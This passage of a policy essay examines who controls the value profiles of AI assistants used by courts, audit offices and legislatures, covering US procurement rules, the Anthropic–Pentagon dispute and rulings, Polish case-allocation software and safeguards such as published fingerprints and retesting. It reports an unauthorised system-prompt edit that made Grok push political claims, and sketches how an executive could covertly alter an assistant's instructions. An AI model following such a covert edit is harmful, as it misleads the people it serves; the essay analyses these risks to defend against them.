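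The legislature does have a mandate. It could settle in a statute whether guidance can bind officers on questions of fact, and the ministry could not then reverse that decision with a memo. But legislation is slow, and no legislature can foresee every conflict. In a parliamentary system, the majority that passes the statute also supports the ministers whose decisions the office reviews. American legislators may also face a constitutional limit. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects much of what a developer writes in its constitution, though they think the government may still refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications. A law about the government's own appeals profile should raise fewer difficulties, since it would not dictate what a company says.

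A public process would include the people whose benefits are at stake. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a small model on the results. That model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well at language and mathematics. So members of the public can produce usable rules. But few people will volunteer to discuss evidence about posted forms, and those who do may mostly be claimants' advocates and former officials.

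The most sensible division of the work gives each party the part it does best. The legislature would decide how deference and impartiality rank, the appeals office would write the clauses and conflict cases, claimants' representatives and the ministry would comment in public, and the developer would advise on wording without a vote. OpenAI reports that people often reach consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely. The appeals office should expect less agreement, because OpenAI's staff share more interests than a ministry and the claimants it has turned down.

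The drafters also need to settle who can approve changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic's document does not say who must approve amendments. That is tolerable for a company still revising an early text, but a claimant who loses an appeal should be able to find out who approved the rules behind the draft decision. Changes should therefore be signed by both the head of the appeals office and someone the ministry can't dismiss, such as a senior judge from outside the ministry.

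The approval record should contain the profile's text, the reasons for each disputed choice, any dissent, the exact version of the base model and all the test results, including failures. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to make their specifications vague or drop difficult parts, and a public office would face the same temptation. If the assistant fails a clause 8% of the time, the office should keep the clause, publish the figure and have officers check that point by hand until the assistant improves. When the vendor replaces the base model, the office needs new test results and new signatures even if the profile's wording hasn't changed.

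## Who buys the system and what the contract says about its values

Even if the appeals office drafts an excellent profile, it may not get it, because the Ministry of Housing signs the contract. The contract sets what the vendor must deliver before it is paid, who may test the system and who can end the arrangement. The American government already writes values into these terms for nearly the whole executive branch at once.

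### Two principles for every agency

The rules start with Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires agency heads to buy only large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) that developers have built to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
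- Ideological neutrality. The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Few people would object to truth-seeking, but neutrality depends on what counts as ideology, and the order's examples all come from one side of politics. In one, an image model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was plainly an error. But the order also classes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as concepts that distort a model's output, and scholars and political parties disagree about both concepts. A vendor could presumably still sell the kind of hiring audit that Evans and colleagues proposed, but listing equity among the system's values, as they did, would be risky.

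*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the president, issued it as memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies should add the principles to existing contracts, where practicable, before extending those contracts. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system.

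Every vendor must supply four things: its acceptable use policy, a card summarising the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency can ask for more if the planned use justifies it, but should avoid demanding model weights. The additional items include system prompts, content filters, bias test results, any training outside the United States, changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and anything a reseller has altered. They cover every layer in which a system's values can be set, so the list would also be a good starting point for a court or an auditor.

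The suggested bias tests are less useful to courts. M-26-04's example is paired prompts on political topics, which measure political neutrality rather than impartiality between the parties to a case.

The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also does not cover an agency's examination of a product under investigation, or AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. Agencies may use free open-source models without the contract terms but should check them first. The memorandum expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so the duty to buy neutral models would continue after the memorandum's instructions expire.

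These rules apply to agencies, which the order defines as the executive and military departments, wholly owned government corporations and independent establishments in the executive branch. The definition leaves out Congress and the courts. It also leaves out the Government Accountability Office, because federal law names that office in a separate paragraph that the order does not cite. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission are covered, and the definition of "agency head" expressly includes commissioners and boards.

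| Body | Do the order and M-26-04 apply? |
|---|---|
| Executive departments, including their inspectors general | Yes |
| Independent regulators | Yes |
| Hearing offices inside agencies | Yes |
| National security systems | No, though OMB encourages it |
| Congress and the Government Accountability Office | No |
| Federal courts | No |

Inspectors general and administrative law judges therefore get their systems on the same terms as the officials whose work they check. The government has in effect given all of them one short value profile. Vought makes a small allowance for differences between tasks, noting in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

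The two principles are a minimum, and an agency could add its own clauses. M-26-04 lists customisable system instructions among the features an agency may ask about. The neutrality principle has an exception for judgements that users can readily see, so a hearing office's profile would be unlikely to violate it if the office published the profile. But the agency that signs the contract decides whether the vendor has breached it. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a claimant who thinks a hearing office's assistant is slanted cannot rely on the order.

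### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The two principles barely address whether a vendor may refuse a use that the government considers lawful. That question led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon used the Claude Gov versions from March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically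 or see how the Pentagon used the model.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also had trouble with refusals when the ordinary commercial Claude rejected some of its prompts. After the agency complained, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. This is about as close as the record comes to a vendor adjusting a model's behaviour for one civilian body, and it required no new theory of government.

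In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the term "any lawful use".

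Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier on security grounds, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

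Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Agencies complied within days, including two independent regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff to stop using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a pending request to use it.

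On 4 March Anthropic received notice of its designation under two laws. That morning a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, had written to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Five days later Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C.

### Writing the answer into contracts

A week after the break, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the rest of the federal government, tried to settle when AI systems could refuse requests under civilian contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft clause for its schedules, the catalogues of pre-negotiated offers from which public bodies order. The clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's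 discretionary policies, and overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

Under the draft, a vendor did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. The vendor would have had to remove a refusal in an output filter or a system prompt, but could have kept one trained into the model. That gave vendors a reason to put their values in the weights, where buyers have the most trouble seeing or changing them.

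Other parts of the draft would have suited a body with its own profile rather well:

- Vendors would make reasonable efforts to give buyers 30 days' access to a major new version before it replaced the old one, and 15 days for a minor one.
- They would report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that materially increased bias or weakened safeguards.
- The government could run its own tests on the live system at any time and keep them secret, which would stop vendors from training towards them.

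The draft's neutrality principle is stricter than the version in the president's order. It bars a contractor from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements, without the order's exception for judgements that users request or can readily see.

Contractors objected, and GSA postponed the clause to a later update of its schedules and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). On 17 June it published a revision under a new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions including a cap on what vendors pay for removing a system and a chance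 to fix a fault before losing the contract.

The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence in its comments of 3 August, the day the comment period closed (summarised in PSC 2026). The narrower licence and the change of title, from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data, suggest that GSA had retreated from the rule against refusals. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), GSA could adopt the clause by a deviation from its acquisition rules, by formal rulemaking or both. It does not appear to have done either yet.

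For military and intelligence systems, which M-26-04 exempts, the president went further. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, sets an "assurance" policy under which agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* summarises this as a ban on vendors disabling or changing such systems without approval. The memorandum is stricter because it covers the capability to do these things as well as the acts themselves.

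How hard this requirement is to meet depends on where the model runs. A model on the Pentagon's own classified network would probably meet it already, because the California case established that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model after delivering it. A service on the vendor's own servers would have difficulty, because the vendor can shut it down, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a week later.

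NSPM-11 also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes the rule to cover companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Breaking Defense reads it as aimed at Anthropic, and says the waivers could let the National Security Agency keep using the company's Mythos model. Both readings are plausible, though the memorandum names no company. It is also hard to describe a usage limit that both sides have signed as preventing use or degrading a system.

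The assurance rule is a good template for a value profile, because a court also needs to know that nobody can modify its assistant without the court's approval. But NSPM-11 leaves approval to "the Federal Government", so a court would have to name itself as the approver instead.

### Two courts, two laws

The California case ended on 27 August with a ruling largely in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law behind one of his two designations. By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could access a model in use. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin also accepted that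 the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

Supporters of the Pentagon thought the judge had given too little weight to its needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. There is also a democratic argument for this position, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but cannot remove Amodei.

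On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026); the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also names Katsas as the author). Before the ruling, the government had told the court that the California decision was irrelevant because the two designations rested on different statutes (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)), and the differences in wording do matter.

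| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Outcome for the designation | Unlawful | Upheld |

Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might "manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depended on what the company did, not why. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange,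 operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's account of Anthropic's later petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, training a model to refuse something is manipulation, even if the vendor announces it in advance.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction between disclosed and hidden limits seems the better one for value profiles, because a buyer can go elsewhere if it reads the list of refusals before signing, but not if it discovers them during an emergency.

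The majority's reading would affect some profiles much more than others. An environment department could hardly call an assistant a threat to national security for refusing to help withhold money for flood barriers. An army's system is more affected because its profile needs a dependable set of refusals. If the army writes the refusals, nobody is manipulating its product. If the vendor trains them in, a defence secretary who thinks a refused act is lawful may be able to exclude the vendor. The ruling therefore tends to move control over a military system's refusals from the vendor to the executive, and any outside limit would have to come from Congress or the courts. It also creates a problem for law-following AI if the vendor trains the refusals in.

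The GSA's March draft would have allowed refusals trained into a model's weights but forbidden those added through filters and system prompts. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, by contrast, makes refusals in the design itself the ground for exclusion.

Both rulings were in force in the autumn, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work while other agencies remained free to use it. The government had already appealed a preliminary order of 26 March in the California case, as Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its own case, arguing that the majority had extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided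 by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How a court, a legislature or an audit office buys

American courts and Congress have more freedom as buyers than executive agencies do. They can sign their own contracts, the executive branch's acquisition regulations don't bind them, and the president must pass their budget requests on to Congress unchanged. A federal court could in principle order a system from any vendor and attach an impartiality profile to the order.

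A court or legislature may well choose to buy through GSA, because GSA has already negotiated the prices and the security paperwork exists. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. A judge or senator who relied on that deal depended on an agency that answers to the president. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service on the day of Trump's post. The post did not bind the Senate, but the Senate's list of approved assistants, issued ten days later, left out Claude.

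Buying through GSA can also subject a buyer to terms it would otherwise be exempt from. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to use GSA's services, which includes Congress and the courts. When placing an order, a buyer could have renegotiated the licence, the privacy rules and the notice of model changes, but not the section with the Unbiased AI Principles. That section also required vendors, when asked, to implement OMB's later directives on AI as far as possible. So a court buying through GSA would have accepted the executive order's principles by contract, even though the order does not cover courts.

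A party group in a legislature might reasonably want an assistant that argues the party's case, and might pay the vendor to set it up. Under the March wording, a vendor who did so would be encoding partisan judgements into the system's output, so the group would have to write the instructions itself.

The draft gave "the Government" ownership of all prompts, including system prompts, and of any model fine-tuned for the contract. This protects a buyer from the vendor, but it may not protect a court from the Justice Department, so a court's contract should name the court as the owner.

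In Britain, the buyer differs between institutions. HM Courts & Tribunals Service, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs the courts' buildings and technology in England and Wales, where judges have Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices. The agency works under an agreement between the minister and the Lord Chief Justice, so judges have some say in how it is run, but the ministry that pays for their software also appears before them in many cases. The National Audit Office is a separate legal body that signs its own contracts, and a commission of members of parliament examines its budget. The House of Commons also runs its own administration. The audit office could therefore order a sceptical profile itself, while judges who wanted an impartial one would have to persuade HM Courts & Tribunals Service.

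The power to sign its own contract is of little use to an institution with too little weight to bargain. A profile costs about the same to write, test and retest whether 300 people use it or 60,000. Suppose the work costs $600,000 a year and a licence costs $400 per user. The profile would then cost $2,000 a year per user for 300 users, but only $10 for 60,000.

| Buyer | Users | Profile cost per user | Total per user |
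|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 60,000 | $10 | $410 |
| Appeals office | 300 | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Twenty appeals offices sharing one profile | 6,000 | $100 | $500 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A single appeals office would pay six times the price of a plain licence, yet the vendor would earn only $120,000 a year in licence income from it. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million in a dispute over two of its terms, so a vendor is unlikely to change its practices for a customer this small. The vendor will probably accept any sensible system prompt, because doing so is free. A small buyer may not get notice of changes, access to old versions or a right to test the live system, because the vendor would have to spend money to provide them.

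Courts in different states or countries have nearly the same duty, so they could agree on most of an impartiality profile and buy as a group. Legislatures would find this harder because their rules of procedure differ more.

A court that orders Copilot deals with Microsoft as a reseller, but the company that trained the underlying model has much of the information the court wants. Vought concedes that what agencies can learn in such cases depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. A court that can afford the staff could run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the vendor couldn't change it. But the contractors' association complains that the June clause puts unworkable obligations on open-weight developers, who often have no contract with the seller, so such models may be harder to order from GSA's catalogue.

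Vendors who sell to federal agencies have already prepared the documents that M-26-04 requires, so even a small buyer such as a court can ask for them. The court can also copy the memorandum's rule that compliance is a condition of payment and apply it to its own acceptance tests. An audit office should look closely at confidentiality terms, since the March draft would have barred the government from disclosing vendors' confidential documents unless the law specifically required it.

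## How an executive could rewrite another body's profile, and what would stop it

A court's profile might contain the clause "Give the government's filings no extra weight." In the housing-benefit case, the clause keeps the assistant from treating the ministry's word that no form arrived as better evidence than the man's word that he posted one. A ministry that loses many such cases has a motive to change the clause. Executive rewriting means any change to another body's profile that the executive makes or forces without that body's free consent. It includes threatening the court's budget until the judges change the clause themselves, but persuading them by argument is ordinary politics.

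Deleting the clause would attract attention, so a more careful ministry would keep it and add "except on matters within the government's own knowledge". The man would then lose the clause's protection, because what arrives in the ministry's mail room is within its own knowledge. So would most people who dispute an official record. The exception still sounds reasonable, because a ministry does know its own business.

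### Editing the instructions or retraining the model

Whoever administers the court's system could add those words to the system prompt. A contractor could also fine-tune the model on past judgments in which judges mostly trusted official records. The clause would stay in place, but the model would follow it less closely.

The best-documented edit of this kind happened at Elon Musk's firm xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented the company's review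 process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. In February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, the company had also blamed an unauthorised change.

People noticed the May edit quickly because Grok posts in public and raised South Africa in conversations about other things. An exception about the government's own knowledge would be harder to notice because it would alter only a small share of summaries, and usually only one judge would read each of them. After xAI published its prompts, it reversed other prompt changes because Grok had given racist answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Outsiders who can read a prompt may spot a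 bad change sooner, but they can't stop the company from making it.

### Software that only the ministry could inspect

Since January 2018, Poland's justice ministry has run a program, the System of Random Allocation of Cases, that assigns cases in the ordinary courts to judges. Moje Państwo Foundation (2021), a Polish transparency group, pointed to media reports that the system had given the same judge several politically sensitive trials of one person. That can happen by chance, since in a division of ten judges a fair draw gives two successive cases to the same judge a tenth of the time. Only someone who could inspect the program and its records would know whether it was chance.

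The foundation asked the ministry for the algorithm and spent four years in litigation. It won in 2021, when the Supreme Administrative Court held that a step-by-step description of the algorithm, in words or diagrams, was public information. The ruling left the limits of this right of access unclear, according to *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, a comment from the University of Warsaw's DELab.

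The program's source code stayed secret. According to Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*, a court refused to order its release, apparently accepting that publication would endanger security. The group planned an appeal. Open Data Kosovo (2023) reported that the ministry was still resisting. Litigants can now cite the secrecy as an argument against the courts themselves. A 2025 text in the EU's Official Journal, available on EUR-Lex, questions the assignment of a judge by a program whose code nobody involved could see or verify.

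In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", after Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced it, and the Polish word for a lottery. According to 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he said IT specialists believed one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. Żurek is a political opponent of Ziobro, so this is only an accusation, but the ministry long refused to release the code, which made the claim hard to refute.

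Żurek's solution was an ordinance under which the program draws only the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case. The head of the department in each court picks the other two members of the panel, following a procedure that the court's president sets. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025), a critical account, objects that the justice ministry selects the court heads who will control two of the three places. If so, the reform moved the ministry's influence from the program to the court heads it selects. Under the old system, a court could at least order the ministry to describe the algorithm.

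### Hosting, money and data

German courts have dealt with a milder version of this problem and set conditions that could be adapted for value profiles. In the state of Hesse, a data centre under the finance administration ran the network that judges worked on. A group of judges argued that this violated their independence. In April 2010 the state's service court, which hears disputes between judges and their employer, ruled that the arrangement was lawful on two conditions. The state had to set binding rules for handling documents from judges' decision-making, and the justice minister had to check compliance together with elected representatives of the judges, as equals. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2011, and the Federal Constitutional Court followed in 2013.

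This history comes from the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines IT-Gesetzes für die Justiz des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2015), a bill from another German state that wanted to meet the same conditions. It concludes that an internal government decree would not be enough and that the protection needed a statute. The bill would have separated the courts' systems from the administration's and, with narrow exceptions, barred administrators from reading or passing on judges' documents. The ban would also have covered metadata and usage logs. The system would have recorded every access, and the ministry would have had to tell a judge promptly when someone opened that judge's documents. A commission of five judges, a prosecutor and a senior court officer would have monitored these rules, with an office needing at most half a staff post.

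These rules protect judges from having their drafts read, the danger raised by the Hessian case. A court with a value profile also needs protection from changes to what it reads. The same safeguards would work if the system also recorded every edit to the standing instructions and notified every judge who relies on them.

A ministry that runs the computers could also swap one model for another. If it only pays for them, it could let the court's licence lapse and offer its own assistant free of charge. The ministry often supplies the files too. If it sends the court its own documents as searchable text with an index, while the claimant's letters arrive as blurry scans, the assistant will find more to quote on the ministry's side, even though nobody has altered the clause.

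### Replacing the people who own the profile

An executive that cannot edit another body's profile may still be able to choose the person who approves it. On 8 May 2025 President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, and later appointed Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. The Library houses the Copyright Office, headed by Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights. According to SCOTUSblog, the fight over Perlmutter's dismissal began on 10 May, a day after her office released an early version of a report on artificial intelligence. Two Justice Department officials, one of them Blanche's choice to replace her, went to the Library to take charge. They left after staff contacted the Capitol Police, according to Stohr's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*.

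Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a properly appointed Librarian could dismiss her. A district judge denied her immediate relief, but in September 2025 an appeals court restored her to her post while the case continued. One appeals judge wrote that Blanche was probably not the lawful acting Librarian, because the law Trump used to appoint him covers only executive agencies (Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025)). The administration replied that the Library counts as an executive agency under that law, and that the president may in any case dismiss anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf. On 30 June 2026, a day after deciding *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in her job (Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026)).

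The Court did not rule on who was right, and her position is still insecure. The House had already passed a bill on 8 June that would have congressional leaders appoint the Librarian and let the president appoint the register (Bloomberg Government, *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch*, 2026). In September a district judge paused her case because of that bill (Moreno, *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation*, 2026). The administration has kept asking the appeals court to let it remove her in the meantime (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

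Even a final victory for Perlmutter might not last. Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, points out that no statute has ever restricted the president's choice of Librarian. The office's apparent independence came from political restraint. A president could nominate a sympathetic Librarian, and if the Senate agreed, the new Librarian could lawfully replace the register at once.

The Library also contains the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts advise Congress. If that service ran a deliberative AI system for the chambers, an acting Librarian from the Justice Department could have approved a new profile for it. The paperwork would have shown the profile owner's consent, though the executive had chosen the person who gave it.

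A more ambitious method is to argue that the profile's owner has always been part of the executive. In April 2025 the America First Legal Foundation, founded by former Trump officials, sued Chief Justice John Roberts and the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts for documents about contacts between court officials and two Democratic members of Congress. Federal courts are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the group argued that the Administrative Office and the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the judiciary, were executive agencies that "must be overseen by the President, not the courts".

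The suit sought only records, but its premise would have put the Administrative Office under the president's oversight. Because that office issues the judiciary's guidance on AI, the president would have come close to controlling every federal court's profile. Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Tosses Trump-Aligned Group's Bid for Judiciary Records*). He found that both bodies belong to the judicial branch and, according to CNN, wrote that nothing in their structure "suggests the President must supervise their employees".

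The same group has sued the Government Accountability Office (O'Hara, Price and Mustafa, 2025, *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Government Accountability Office*). The office replied that it belongs to the legislative branch and has no executive officers or powers. The court had not ruled when O'Hara, Price and Mustafa last updated the record in September 2025.

### Terms, vendors and updates

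New purchasing terms can defeat the clause without replacing anyone. Suppose the court's contract comes up for renewal and the ministry's standard conditions now require AI systems to "treat official records as accurate unless shown otherwise". If those conditions override the profile, the clause stays in the text but no longer applies in practice. Executive orders on legal interpretation, such as Executive Order 14215, could have a similar effect on hearing offices inside agencies.

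Pressure on the vendor leaves even less evidence. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public because the company refused. A vendor that earns a hundred times more from ministries than from courts might quietly accept a suggestion that its next model give official documents more weight, and judges would receive that model too.

Sometimes nobody intends the change. For example, the vendor might replace the base model with one that applies "no extra weight" to the government's legal arguments but not to its statements of fact. The executive hasn't rewritten the profile in this case, but a ministry that notices the error and benefits from it has no reason to report it.

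### What each safeguard closes

A separate contract and budget let the court choose the administrator, refuse the ministry's standard terms and keep the system even if the ministry would prefer to end it. They don't protect the court if the vendor wants to please a bigger customer or the executive can cut the court's budget.

Hosting the model on the court's own computers prevents outside edits and unrequested updates, but it requires a lot of staff. Schleswig-Holstein's government rejected a separate IT operation for its courts partly because it could not find the posts. A bill in the Thüringer Landtag, Thuringia's parliament, lists the difficulty of recruiting technicians at public-sector pay as a reason for outsourcing. Authority over the IT staff also matters more than where they are based. When Thuringia proposed to place an IT office at its highest ordinary court, the Thüringer Verwaltungsrichterverein,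 an association of administrative judges, objected that this would mean little unless the courts could tell the office what to do.

A published text with a change log shows edits to the instructions, but only to the extent that the published text matches the text in use. It doesn't show retraining. The log should be kept where the person who edits the profile can't alter it, such as on a site run by the legislature.

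Cryptographic fingerprints address the matching problem. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file, from a single clause to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single comma changes the code completely. Nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same code, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

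When the court approves a version of the profile, it would publish the fingerprint and give copies to the bar association and the legislature. Anyone with access to the running system could later recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. But the ministry's own technicians could keep reporting the old fingerprint even after the profile changes, so the court needs its own inspector. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the court can check the fingerprint of the model's instructions but has to trust the vendor about the weights.

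Fingerprints would have suited the Polish dispute. An auditor could have read the source code in confidence and published its fingerprint, and an inspector could then have checked that the ministry's server held the same code, without making the program public. The auditor would also have had to look for a manual override, since the accusation was that someone in the ministry could intervene.

Retesting catches changes that leave the profile's text alone, including those that come through the data, as long as the test files reach the system in the same form as real ones. But a series of small changes can go undetected. Suppose the court runs the same 1,000 closed cases before and after an update, and the government wins 25 that it lost before and loses 15 that it won before. McNemar's test gives (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the court approves the update.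 After four more updates with the same result, the government has gained 50 cases in 1,000 without failing a test. If the court compares the fifth update with the version it first approved, it might find 90 changes one way and 40 the other, which gives 19.2. The court should therefore always test against the original version. It needs to keep only that version's answers, so it can still run the test if the vendor has retired the model.

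Requiring two bodies to approve each change is the best protection against the executive replacing a profile's owners. Bavarian law already provides for an IT council to protect judges' independence, and its members, who include a court president and a ministry nominee, have equal votes. For a value profile, the second body should be outside both the ministry and the court's own hierarchy. If the executive appoints half of the members and influences the promotion of the rest, equal votes provide very little protection.

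A statute can name the profile owner, list the bodies that must consent and exempt the profile from general purchasing rules. Bremen's 2022 law on computing in its courts, the *Gesetz über den Einsatz der Informations- und Kommunikationstechnik bei Gerichten und Staatsanwaltschaften*, requires special protection for judicial independence. But legislators bargain over such protection. The House bill would shield the Librarian of Congress from the president but give the president control over the register of copyrights. First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office* also criticizes the bill for leaving out the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office.

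A right to sue makes the other rules enforceable, though slowly. Perlmutter waited four months for reinstatement, and she knew that someone had tried to dismiss her, whereas a court may not know that its profile has been rewritten. If a court decides 500 benefit appeals a month, a rewritten clause would affect 2,000 people in four months. The statute should therefore restore the last approved version as soon as somebody files a credible claim, and keep it in place until the judges decide. It should also let litigants and individual judges sue, because a profile owner installed by the executive won't.

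In the table, "stops" means the executive would have to defeat the safeguard first, "reveals" means outsiders could find out, and "reverses" means a court could undo the change. A dash means the safeguard does little.

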